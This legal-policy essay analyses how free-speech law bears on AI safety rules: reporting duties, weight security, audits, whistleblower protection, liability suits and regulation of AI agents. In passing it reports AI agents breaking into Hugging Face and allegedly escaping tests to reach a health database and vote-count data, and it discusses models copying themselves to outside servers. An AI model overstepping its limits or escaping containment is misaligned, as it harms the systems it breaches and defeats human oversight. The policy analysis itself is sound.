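A compute reporting requirement would probably survive in the Ninth Circuit, but the government should expect some First Amendment review, because the court has treated even the forced disclosure of commercial information as enough to trigger it. If a bill requires a report and regulates nothing else, its primary effect is to compel a statement, which weakens the argument that the burden on speech is incidental. The government would then ask for the lenient test that courts apply to factual, uncontroversial commercial disclosures, which the Ninth Circuit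 describes as a form of rational-basis review. That test does not clearly fit a confidential filing, but the government would have a good case even under a stricter one, because it has almost no less restrictive way to learn a number that only the developer knows.

SB 53's incident reports also look fairly safe from challenge, since they mostly concern injuries, thefts and losses of control. The law requires more judgement from large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. A challenger could call these compelled opinions. California could reply that the developer is summarising an assessment of mass casualties or enormous property damage rather than deciding which ideas are harmful. That reply is weakest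 for the part of the definition of catastrophic risk that covers help with weapons, because someone may have to read a model's answers to assess that risk. The legislature reduced this problem by excluding information that people can already find elsewhere in a similar form.

### Two versions of one form

The table shows how a regulator could cover the same subjects with questions of fact or questions of judgement.

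| Subject | Version asking for facts | Version asking for judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | How many operations did the run use, and how did you count them? | Is this model too powerful for public use? |
| Testing | Which tests for biological-weapons assistance did you run, and what were the scores? | Could the model's answers spread harmful ideas about science? |
| Incident | What happened, when, and how many people were injured? | Did the model's answers have a harmful influence on users? |
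| Response | Which accounts or systems did you shut down, and when? | How will you stop users from seeing harmful content, and by what date? |

A court would probably treat the factual version as a routine business report. The other version is close to the form in *NetChoice*, especially because its last question would require the developer to define harmful content and plan how to remove it. Marking this version confidential would not solve the problem.

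The factual version gives the regulator less insight into what the results mean. A test score may mean little to an official who does not know how hard the test was, and the developer's staff are often best placed to judge whether a result is alarming. A drafter can recover some of that insight by asking for a copy of any risk assessment the company has already written. The company then has to hand over an existing document rather than form a new opinion for the state, but this gives companies a reason to write fewer assessments. Another option is to require an estimate of a physical danger, such as the chance that thieves could copy the weights. The Ninth Circuit's remark about measuring other risks gives some support for this option, though the court did not decide the point.

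Drafters should also prepare for a court to strike down part of the law. In *NetChoice*, the judges blocked several other provisions because they referred to the report and no longer made grammatical sense without it. One of them gave businesses 90 days to correct violations before the state could sue. Unlike the children's law, SB 53 has a clause that preserves the rest of the law if a court strikes down one part. Such a clause helps, but it is safer to put any question that calls for judgement in a separate section that no other duty depends on.

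### What reports cannot do

Reporting requirements inform a regulator but do not themselves prevent a developer from releasing a dangerous model. A developer could report a dangerous test result and release the model the same day without breaking the reporting rule. Incident reports arrive after something has gone wrong, and a 15-day deadline may leave enough time for the damage to spread. Officials can act sooner only if they have some other legal power and enough technical staff to understand the reports.

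If developers find ways to get the same abilities from less computing, the threshold of 10²⁶ operations may also miss dangerous models while still covering older, weaker ones. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* describes the state's remedy, an annual review of SB 53's definitions that starts by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them and whether outsiders can check this. It can only recommend a new threshold, which the legislature would have to adopt.

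## Securing weights, auditing developers and protecting employees who report

Officials can learn from a report that a model is dangerous, but someone at the company still has to act. Legislatures can require a developer to secure its model weights, hire an outside auditor, check its customers and let employees report concerns to the authorities. Most of these duties carry little risk under free-speech law. When the risk is greater, the cause is often loose wording, which can make a duty to secure weights also a ban on publishing them.

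### Guarding weights against theft

A thief who copies a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organisation, cited training cost estimates of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen model costs an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly.

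After interviewing 32 experts, RAND proposed five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop:

- SL1: amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers
- SL2: professional hackers making opportunistic attacks
- SL3: criminal syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees
- SL4: most standard operations by the world's leading state-backed hacking groups
- SL5: top-priority operations by the most capable of those groups

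The table gives some of the controls at two of these levels. Each level also includes everything in the levels below it.

| Area | SL2 | SL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Weights stay on servers, never on staff laptops | Weights stay on dedicated devices under central control |
| Access | Staff need a hardware security key for sensitive actions | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying harder |
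| Monitoring | The company logs sensitive actions and tracks every copy on its network | Software flags unusual activity, and people review sensitive actions |
| Staff | Everyone takes regular security training | The company runs a programme to detect insider threats |
| Testing | Outsiders review the company's security | An elite outside team attacks the system with access to its design and code |

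SL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave, which helps because frontier weights take up terabytes. At a limit of one megabyte per second, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy a one-terabyte model, which gives the security team time to notice.

A duty to take these precautions doesn't restrict anyone's speech. The developer can still publish research about the model, sell access to it and say what it likes. Thieves have no First Amendment right to take a company's weights, even if weights count as speech. A court would probably apply rational-basis review and uphold the rule.

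Copying RAND's whole list into a statute would be a mistake, because SL3 also calls for companies to monitor and block "potentially malicious queries", which would legally require them to examine what users type. A limit on queries per account, also on the list, would make it harder to imitate a model by questioning it at length, without anyone having to read the questions. RAND describes its benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

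Drafters should also leave research ideas out of security requirements. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the five-level approach to the technical insights behind models, mainly through compartmentalization, which limits who knows what. A company may adopt that policy for itself, but a law requiring it would stop researchers from telling colleagues, and probably the public, what they had discovered. A court would see that as a restriction on speech, much like classifying the research.

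### How a theft rule becomes a publication ban

Suppose a bill requires developers to ensure that no outside party obtains the weights of a covered model. The sponsor may have had hackers in mind, but the rule would also ban open release, because posting weights online lets outside parties obtain them. Open-weight developers would oppose the bill in the legislature and could challenge it in court, where the government would have to defend a restriction on publishing rather than a security standard.

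The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), usually called SB 315, avoids this problem. It requires large developers to describe and follow their practices for protecting "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". The provision doesn't cover published weights, and because it concerns only "unauthorized" transfers, developers remain free to share their unreleased weights. A bill that defined authorization as a state agency's permission would instead require developers to get a licence to publish.

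Illinois lets each developer choose its own security practices. A legislature that wanted a minimum standard could write:

> A developer shall take reasonable measures to prevent criminal groups and company insiders from copying, altering or transferring the weights of a covered model without the developer's permission. This duty ends when the developer makes the weights publicly available, and nothing in this section limits its freedom to do so.

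This wording gives up a good deal of safety. A developer could guard a dangerous model's weights and then publish them, exposing the public to the same risk of misuse as if someone had stolen them. RAND accepts that guarding individual copies has no value once a model is public, and says that the decision to release should depend on whether the risks justify controlling access. A legislature that wants to restrict release should do so in a separate section, so that a court can strike down the restriction without removing the protection against theft.

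### Illinois's annual audits

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it goes significantly further than the California and New York laws because it requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The law uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's SB 53, and the law firm Akerman estimates that it covers perhaps a dozen companies.

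The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the section on safety frameworks, including its duty to follow its own framework. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the auditor's pay depend on the result. The auditor can see any material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and take no notes. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

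An audit of this kind does not show that a model is safe, because a developer with an undemanding framework could pass easily while one that promised more failed.

Some leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, supported the bill, which passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5. The objections Akerman records were about readiness rather than censorship. For example, the Computer and Communications Industry Association warned that Illinois had no standards or qualified evaluators in place.

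### Publishing an auditor's opinion

A developer might still have a compelled-speech claim. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, it must post a summary and a redacted copy on its own website. In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer "substantially complied", assess the developer's internal controls and recommend improvements if there were material deviations. The developer may therefore have to publish judgements it thinks are wrong. TechNet, an industry group, complained that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations", and a challenger could build a First Amendment argument on that complaint.

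Akerman thinks a court could treat SB 315's disclosures as factual and apply the lenient test for commercial disclosures from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Akerman contrasts SB 315 with a California law, AB 587, which faced First Amendment problems in the Ninth Circuit because it made social media companies reveal their opinions on what counts as hate speech or misinformation. SB 315 requires developers to disclose what protocols they have adopted and what their auditors found.

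Akerman is probably right about the outcome, but its reasoning is a little too quick. An auditor's having reached a certain conclusion is a fact, but a state could say the same of any opinion it forced a company to print. Illinois has a better defence in the subject of the opinion, because the auditor compares a company's behaviour with the law and the company's own written plan, and does not decide which ideas are harmful. The auditor also signs the report, so readers are unlikely to mistake it for the developer's view, and the developer can post a reply. A court would probably apply the lenient test, although a judge who saw the report as something other than commercial speech could apply a stricter one.

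Illinois could remove most of this risk by publishing the reports itself. Developers must already send the redacted version to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, and the Act's exemption from public-records law covers only unredacted copies. The public would lose very little if the reports appeared on a state website instead of the developer's.

### California's rules for auditors

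California chose to regulate auditors without requiring developers to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026.

The first, SB 813, directs the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a system by 2028 for designating expert auditors, called independent verification organizations. No developer has to hire one, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that follows the state's standards is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. In July, the bill had concerned a new AI standards and safety commission, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The final version offers almost no basis for a free-speech challenge because it does not compel developers to say anything. But a developer with serious problems can avoid scrutiny by not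 hiring an auditor.

Under the version of AB 1405 in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from 2029 without registering with the state. Because an auditor's product is largely a written opinion, the law puts a condition on producing that opinion. It would probably survive a First Amendment challenge where it applies to paid compliance work. Registration requires business details, a description of the auditor's methods and a fee that covers the state's costs, and officials cannot reject an auditor for its conclusions. In *Chiles*, the Supreme Court noted that licensing laws had traditionally dealt with qualifications, and AB 1405 does roughly the same.

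The weak point is the definition of a covered audit, which includes any audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a developer needs to comply with state law, and does not say that the developer must have commissioned it. If an advocacy group asked a university researcher to investigate whether a company is obeying SB 53, the state could argue that she must register before she starts. She would have a strong First Amendment defence, because she is investigating a matter of public concern and the company is not her client. The legislature could avoid the dispute by limiting the term to audits "that a developer commissions to satisfy a requirement of state law". This would not reduce safety, and independent critics could work without registering.

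Registration alone will not make auditors independent. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article republished by Senator Jerry McNerney's office, the evaluation group METR used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI to investigate an attack by OpenAI's models on the AI platform Hugging Face. METR did the work with a model from the same family. SB 315 allows developers to compensate auditors, so it would probably permit a similar arrangement. A legislature could address this by setting the terms of auditors' access, which would regulate a business relationship without restricting what auditors conclude.

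### Checking customers and keeping logs

Among the rules on how developers deal with customers, identity checks are the most likely to burden users' speech. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold foreign communist mail until the addressee asked for it in writing. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), it protected anonymous leaflets. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and political doubts that they would not want linked to their names, and some would stop asking if they had to show identification.

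A law requiring every chatbot user to show identification would apply regardless of what they asked, so a court might use intermediate scrutiny. The government would still struggle to defend the law, because it would burden every user when very few pose a catastrophic danger. The Texas ruling on age checks would be of limited help, because Texas was keeping minors from sexual material they had no right to see, whereas adults have a right to ask about history or medicine.

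Identification requirements are better based on what customers buy than on what they ask about. A rule that covered only people who ask about dangerous subjects would be content-based and invite strict scrutiny. A cloud company can identify anyone who rents enough chips to train a frontier model, much as a bank identifies people who open accounts. A developer can do the same for customers who want to retrain its model or connect it to laboratory equipment. However, someone planning an attack through an ordinary chat account could remain anonymous.

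Access logs cause similar difficulties if they record what people wrote. A log of which account used a model, when and how heavily can help investigators detect a stolen password or an unusual burst of activity. A duty to keep every conversation for years would create a large record of people's private questions, which officials could later demand. A drafter can require only usage logs and make officials get a court order for any conversations a company chooses to keep. Under that rule, investigators might find that a conversation they need no longer exists.

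### Shutting down a model and keeping promises

A duty to be able to shut down a model is an engineering requirement, like an emergency stop on a factory machine. It does not affect what the model says or who may use it, so a court would probably apply rational-basis review. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, included such a duty. But if the duty covers every copy of a model, nobody can release open weights, because a developer cannot shut down copies on other people's computers. A bill should therefore limit the duty to "all copies under the developer's control".

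A government power to order a shutdown is much riskier. Shutting down a chatbot would stop millions of people from using it to read and write, including those who had done nothing wrong. The order would be easier to defend if the law allowed it only in a physical or technical emergency, such as a model copying itself onto outside servers, and guaranteed a prompt hearing before a judge. If an official could order a shutdown because a model was spreading harmful ideas, a court would probably treat the order as a prior restraint.

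SB 315 also requires developers to comply with their own safety frameworks. This is closer to enforcing a promise than to regulating speech, at least when the promise is to test a model or restrict access to its weights. The distinction is less clear when a developer promises that its model will refuse certain questions, because the state would have to read the model's answers to prove a violation. The developer could then argue that Illinois was penalising it for its model's speech. Illinois would reply that the developer chose to make the promise, but the law requires it to have a framework that covers risks such as help with weapons. A drafter could make this challenge less likely by limiting penalties to broken promises about testing, security and staffing, but the state could then do nothing about a broken promise on refusals.

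The duty also gives companies a reason to promise less. The Illinois General Assembly's text lets a developer materially change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company may therefore be able to weaken an inconvenient commitment before an auditor finds a breach.

### Protecting employees who report

Employees often know about a danger before any auditor or regulator does, but their contracts may discourage them from reporting it. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to agree never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should not have existed. OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers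 and released most former employees from them.

The First Amendment does not bind OpenAI, but a legislature can stop employers from using contracts to hide dangers. California did this in the part of SB 53 that amends its Labor Code. ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) explains that developers may not use rules or policies to prevent covered employees from reporting certain dangers or violations of the Act.

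SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who finds a problem outside her role may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53. The law protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate, but not to a newspaper.

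An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If she shows that her report probably contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. A judge can order temporary relief during the case and award attorney's fees if she wins.

Illinois has similar rules. The engrossed bill, a version from before the final law, requires large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and to send monthly updates to the person who made the report. They must also share the reports with their officers and directors at least quarterly, excluding any whom the report accuses.

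At the federal level, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would cover contractors as well as employees, and its remedies include reinstatement and double back pay. Shortly before Pritzker signed SB 315, Akerman wrote that no federal law governing generative AI appeared imminent.

Whistleblower protection is unusual among AI safety measures because it increases speech. It removes a private restriction on employees, who still choose whether to speak. Civil-liberties groups that would fight an output filter therefore have good reason to support it. A developer could object to having to notify employees of their rights, but the notice is factual and describes the law. The ban on retaliation regulates how an employer treats its staff, so a court would probably apply rational-basis review.

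Trade secrets are the main limit on these laws. An employee may be unable to explain a danger without describing a training method or a flaw in the company's security, and publishing those details could help a competitor or a thief. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A model can be dangerous even when no one has broken the law, so that immunity may not cover a report about it. A state AI law can narrow this gap by protecting reports of danger as well as violations, as SB 53 does, and by keeping the reports confidential.

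In June 2024 *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter from current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, called on companies not to retaliate against employees who go public with confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. A statute could protect such disclosures, except for weights, passwords and technical details that would help an attacker. Developers would resist because they would have to trust employees to judge what is safe to reveal. Without this protection, the public depends on officials to act on what they learn in private.

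Weight-security rules can also conflict with whistleblower protection. The insider-threat programme that RAND recommends at SL3 could flag an employee who copies internal test results for the attorney general. A bill that contains both should state that developers cannot use the security duty as a defence to a retaliation claim, and that employees may give officials evidence of a danger but not the weights.

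## Making developers liable after harm occurs

Audits and whistleblower laws can reveal a danger, but they don't compensate the people it injures. Liability law lets injured people sue the developer for damages. A developer that expects to pay damages has a reason to take care, and no official has to decide in advance what it may build. Free-speech law mostly doesn't restrict these suits, unless the harm came from what the model's output communicated to someone.

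### What an injured person must prove

If criminals used a model to break into a hospital's network, and equipment failed and patients died, the families could sue the developer on several legal theories at once. Michigan Public (2026) reported that five people who say abusers used AI to turn their childhood photographs into sexual abuse material have sued the companies behind the models for negligence, defective design and public nuisance, among other claims.

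Negligence means failing to take reasonable care. The families would have to prove four things:

1. Duty: the developer owed them reasonable care. Companies usually owe this when their own activity creates a risk of physical harm, but courts hesitate to make anyone answer for a stranger's crime.
2. Breach: the developer took less care than a reasonable company would have.
3. Causation: the patients would have lived if the developer had taken care, and their deaths were a foreseeable result. A criminal's deliberate act can break this chain if the developer had no reason to expect it.
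4. Damage: the families suffered a loss that the law recognises. Many states bar most negligence claims for purely financial loss, so a business that lost only sales might recover nothing.

Under Judge Learned Hand's formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a defendant is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Juries rarely do this arithmetic, but the formula explains why a company handling a very dangerous model has to spend more on safety.

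A claim for defective design focuses on the product rather than on how careful the company was. In many states, the families would have to describe a reasonable alternative design, such as a version of the model that scans networks only for verified security firms. California law is more favorable to plaintiffs because once they show that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

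The families would also have to persuade the court that a model is a product, a category that judges developed for physical goods. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge treated a chatbot app as a product, but only for claims based on defects in the app, not on the ideas it expressed. At least five suits against OpenAI are now grouped in San Francisco under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026), but that title does not decide whether a model is a product.

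Under strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, the families would not have to prove carelessness. The usual example is a company that blasts with explosives, which must pay for the damage however careful it was. Courts mainly ask whether the activity remains highly dangerous even when everyone takes care, and whether it is uncommon. The families would still have to prove that the activity caused their injury, and that the injury came from the danger that makes the activity abnormal.

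Plaintiffs could use developers' own admissions on the question of care. A complaint quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* alleges that the companies know "there is no reliable method to control their AI systems". Developers would argue that the activity is common because hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. The families could answer that nearly everyone uses electricity, but few companies run nuclear reactors. Courts have been slow to add new activities to this category, so a legislature that wants strict liability for frontier models should enact it.

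### Why liability usually counts as regulating conduct

General liability law applies to developers as it does to railways and landlords. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court let a man sue newspapers that had promised not to name him and then did, because the law on broken promises applies to everyone. A suit over a badly guarded server is an easier case, and a court would probably see no First Amendment question in it.

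Liability also requires no permit, and a developer pays only if a plaintiff proves an injury, as in the malpractice suits discussed in *Chiles*.

But a court's order to pay damages is government action. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), an Alabama city commissioner had won $500,000 over a civil-rights advertisement containing small errors. The Supreme Court overturned the award, observing that it was a thousand times the maximum fine under Alabama's criminal libel law. Since then, a public official suing for defamation has had to prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

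### When the harm comes from words

Three other cases show how far a plaintiff can get by blaming words for a physical injury.

*Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) concerned a Ku Klux Klan leader's speech at a rally. The Supreme Court held that a state may punish someone for advocating crime only if the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Courts apply the same test in lawsuits for damages. A chatbot that praised violence to a user months before an attack would rarely meet that test, because the attack was not yet imminent.

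In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate what they had picked and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the publisher, holding that the ideas in a book are not a product and that a publisher has no duty to check an author's facts. The court contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which courts had treated as products because pilots use them like a compass, and remarked that software that fails to work as intended might be similar to the charts. A plaintiff injured by an AI system would rely on that remark, while the developer would compare its chatbot to the encyclopedia.

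*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) is the main precedent for plaintiffs. A hired killer had followed a manual for contract murder, and the victims' families sued its publisher, Paladin. For the purposes of its summary judgment motion, Paladin conceded that it had intended criminals to use the book and had assisted this killer. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not bar the suit. But it cautioned that foreseeing misuse might not be enough for liability in other cases, since publishers of chemistry books can also foresee misuse.

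AI developers do not fit either case neatly. A developer knows that some of its users are malicious, and may have published test results showing that its model can help them, but it does not want them to succeed. Plaintiffs would probably lose under *Rice* unless they could show that the developer knew what a particular user was planning and kept helping. They would have a much better chance if courts decided that a model's output is not the developer's speech, a question the Supreme Court has not settled.

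### Three claims against one developer

The table compares three suits that the same company might face. All of them could follow an equally deadly attack.

| What happened | What the plaintiff blames | Hardest point to prove | Speech defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves stole the weights and used the model in an attack | Careless security | The attack would have failed without the stolen model | Almost none: the claim is about guarding a file |
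| An AI agent broke into a hospital's system | Weak limits on what the agent could reach | A reasonable safeguard would have stopped it | Weak: the agent's commands operated a computer and informed nobody |
| A user read the model's instructions and followed them | The model's answer | The answer made the difference, and the developer intended or knew of the crime | Strong: *Brandenburg* and *Winter* favour the developer, and *Rice* is a narrow exception |

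California has made it easier to sue a developer over harm caused by its AI agent. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) describes a state law under which a developer cannot defend itself by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. For example, OpenAI could not have used that defense in a California court after its agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but it could still have disputed whether better safeguards would have prevented the break-in.

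The claim over instructions resembles part of Florida's suit against OpenAI, which refers to a gunman's use of ChatGPT before a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI said publicly that ChatGPT "is not responsible for this terrible crime" and is a general-purpose tool, according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*. This argument is about causation and does not depend on the First Amendment.

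A plaintiff can sometimes avoid the speech defence by suing over how the company acted on what it knew. Engadget reports a claim that OpenAI flagged the account of the suspect in a shooting at Tumbler Ridge, Canada, but did not report the threats to the police. A suit over that failure would not require a court to punish OpenAI for anything ChatGPT wrote. The plaintiff would still need to show that OpenAI had a duty to alert the police, and such a duty would give companies a reason to read more private conversations.

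A legislature could write the distinction into a statute:

> A developer is liable for physical injury and property damage caused by its failure to take reasonable care to secure a covered model's weights or to limit the actions of its AI agents. This section creates no liability for harm that occurs because a person read or heard a model's output.

A court would probably apply rational-basis review. But the second sentence has a serious drawback, since it leaves out help with biological weapons, one of the main reasons for regulating frontier models. The legislature could cover some of that help by adding an exception for developers that knowingly help a particular person commit a violent crime, as *Rice* allows.

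### The suit to freeze development

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits (Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI, Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX Super Intelligence in San Francisco Superior Court. According to Nagle (2026) in *Just the Docs*, they aim to freeze frontier AI development.

The plaintiffs ask for an immediate order barring each company from building or deploying any system more capable than its most advanced current model. According to Nagle, they also want the court to stop AI systems from autonomously directing AI research. The complaint alleges that agents escaped from tests and reached outside systems, including a government health database and a state's vote-count data.

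The suit makes a single claim, under California's Unfair Competition Law. Private plaintiffs can win an injunction or the return of money under that statute, but not damages. The nonprofits argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with rights that everyone shares, such as public health. Polluting a river is one example of a public nuisance.

The advocacy groups must also show that they themselves lost money or property. According to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, they claim to have diverted resources from other work to respond to the threat. The California Supreme Court held in 2023 that such costs to an organisation can qualify as lost money or property.

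Proving the danger may be harder. Boston 25 News reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four, but that is a forecast about the whole technology. A judge would want evidence that each defendant's next model threatens serious harm, and courts have traditionally been cautious about stopping a nuisance that has not happened yet. A California judge may also decline an unfair-competition case that would require the court to set complex economic policy. The lawsuit had changed nothing for the companies' customers when Tom's Guide covered it in *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*.

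### How an injunction changes the free-speech question

A developer facing damages can release its model and accept the risk of paying later. An injunction removes that choice, because a company that disobeys it is in contempt of court. A coalition of nonprofits wants an injunction before harm occurs. Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* reports their argument that California law lets them act now rather than wait for "a mass casualty event". But the order would also keep the public from using models that had harmed nobody, so the companies could call it a prior restraint.

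In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court ruled that officials had imposed an unconstitutional prior restraint when they used a nuisance law to shut down a newspaper that accused them of corruption. In *Arcara*, the Court allowed a bookshop to be closed because the nuisance was prostitution on the premises, which had nothing to do with the books. The nonprofits' allegations about hacking resemble *Arcara*, but their allegations about help with bioweapons are closer to *Near*, because much of that danger comes from what a model tells people.

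Even a content-neutral injunction faces a somewhat harder test than a content-neutral statute. Under *Madsen v. Women's Health Center* (1994), the injunction may burden no more speech than necessary to serve a significant government interest. If the court treated releasing a model as speech, a freeze on all more capable systems would probably fail this test, because a judge could instead order the companies to isolate their agents from outside networks during tests. The narrower order would probably pass, but it would do little to address the nonprofits' larger fear of a permanent loss of control over later systems.

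Florida's suit shows the same shift. It began in June 2026 with claims of deceptive practices, negligence, failure to warn and public nuisance, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Faces Court Bid To Freeze ChatGPT Development*. In September the state asked for a temporary injunction. Among the orders listed in WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026) are:

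- no new models without independent safeguards and third-party approval
- a warning about ChatGPT's risks at every login
- no first-person language from ChatGPT

The first would work like a licensing system created by a judge rather than a legislature. The second compels speech, and the third regulates which words a chatbot may use. Florida would have a better chance of defending an order limited to testing and security. Florida argues that it need not separately prove irreparable harm because a state statute authorises the injunction, but the statute cannot relax the First Amendment's requirements.

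Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reported that the motion was still pending when the nonprofits sued. Eight other states had sued OpenAI in October, seeking financial penalties and a ban on self-improving models unless the company can ensure they are aligned with human values. A judge would struggle to enforce that condition without deciding whose values count. Requiring the model to stay within the permissions its operators set would be easier to test and much less open to challenge, although a model could obey its permissions and still be dangerous.

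### Catastrophes that no company could pay for

The main safety objection to liability is that a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets runs a 1-in-1,000 risk each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer's expected payment is only $50 million, because bankruptcy would limit what it pays to $50 billion.

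Now suppose a safeguard costing $200 million a year would halve the risk. It would prevent $500 million of expected harm, so under Hand's formula the developer is negligent if it does not adopt it. But the safeguard would reduce what the developer itself expects to pay by only $25 million, so a company that cared only about money would not buy it.

A legislature could require insurance. With $150 billion of cover on top of the developer's assets, a fair premium would be $150 million a year, or $75 million with the safeguard. A legislature could also fine near misses, such as an agent escaping from a test without hurting anyone. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed a similar remedy, punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have become catastrophes. If near misses happen once in ten years on average, and the safeguard halves them too, a $4 billion fine gives these figures:

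| Rule | Expected yearly cost without safeguard | With safeguard | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability only | $50 million | $25 million | $25 million |
| Liability and insurance | $200 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Liability, insurance and near-miss fines | $600 million | $300 million | $300 million |

Only the last rule makes the safeguard worth buying. The example favors insurance because it assumes that insurers can tell a careful developer from a careless one and will sell that much cover. Anthropic told the Securities and Exchange Commission in November 2026 that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident, according to the complaint that Athrappully describes. Nuclear power offers a partial model. Under the Price-Anderson Act, reactor owners buy private cover and must all contribute if one of them has a serious accident, but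 the Act caps what they pay.

Near-miss fines also avoid the problem of proving that a model caused harm. After an attack, it may be impossible to show that the criminals would have failed without a particular model, especially if they used several. To fine a developer for an agent's escape, a regulator has to prove only that the escape happened. But the fines would have to be far larger than the $1 million to $3 million penalties in the California and Illinois laws, and a developer would challenge a $4 billion fine as excessive under the Eighth Amendment.

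An insurance duty regulates a company's finances, so a court would probably apply rational-basis review. Stricter review is more likely if the duty covers anyone who publishes weights, because a university that could not buy a policy could not publish. For near-miss fines, the level of scrutiny depends on how the law defines a near miss. If the definition includes dangerous answers that nobody acted on, the state is punishing words that caused no injury, and strict scrutiny is likely. A definition limited to stolen weights, break-ins and escaped agents avoids that problem, but the fines would then give a developer no financial reason to fix a model that explains how to grow a pathogen.

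## Regulating what AI agents do

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a program that runs code. It can spend someone's money or break into a computer, and governments have long regulated both with few First Amendment problems. But the model inside an agent mostly produces text, so a developer could try to defend even a break-in as speech because nearly everything the agent does begins as words.

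### From text to action

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy two boxes of printer paper. The agent works in a loop:

1. The developer has given the model a list of tools and a format for using each one.
2. The model writes a structured command, such as `place_order(item="printer paper", quantity=2)`.
3. A separate program recognises the format and sends the order to the shop.
4. The program adds the shop's reply to the text the model reads, and the model either writes another command or tells the user that the order went through.

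The same command would have done nothing if nobody had connected the model to a shop. The surrounding software lets the agent act, and it can also check each command before running it.

The main answer to the defence that an AI agent's commands are speech is that the law can regulate a command's effect, whatever its form. A bank robber's note to the teller is also writing, but prosecutors charge him with taking the money.

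The closest precedent is *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), in which the Commodity Futures Trading Commission sued the sellers of Recurrence, a program that told customers when to buy and sell currency futures. The sellers advertised it as a system to follow without second-guessing. They argued that having to register as trading advisers violated the First Amendment. A federal appeals court disagreed, reasoning that the sellers meant customers to obey the signals mechanically, so the words worked like commands to a machine, even though a person carried them out. An AI agent's purchase is an easier case because no person has to act between the command and the order.

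*Vartuli* binds only the federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the same appeals court held that computer code is speech when it conveys information to human readers. But the court applied only intermediate scrutiny to a restriction aimed at what the code did.

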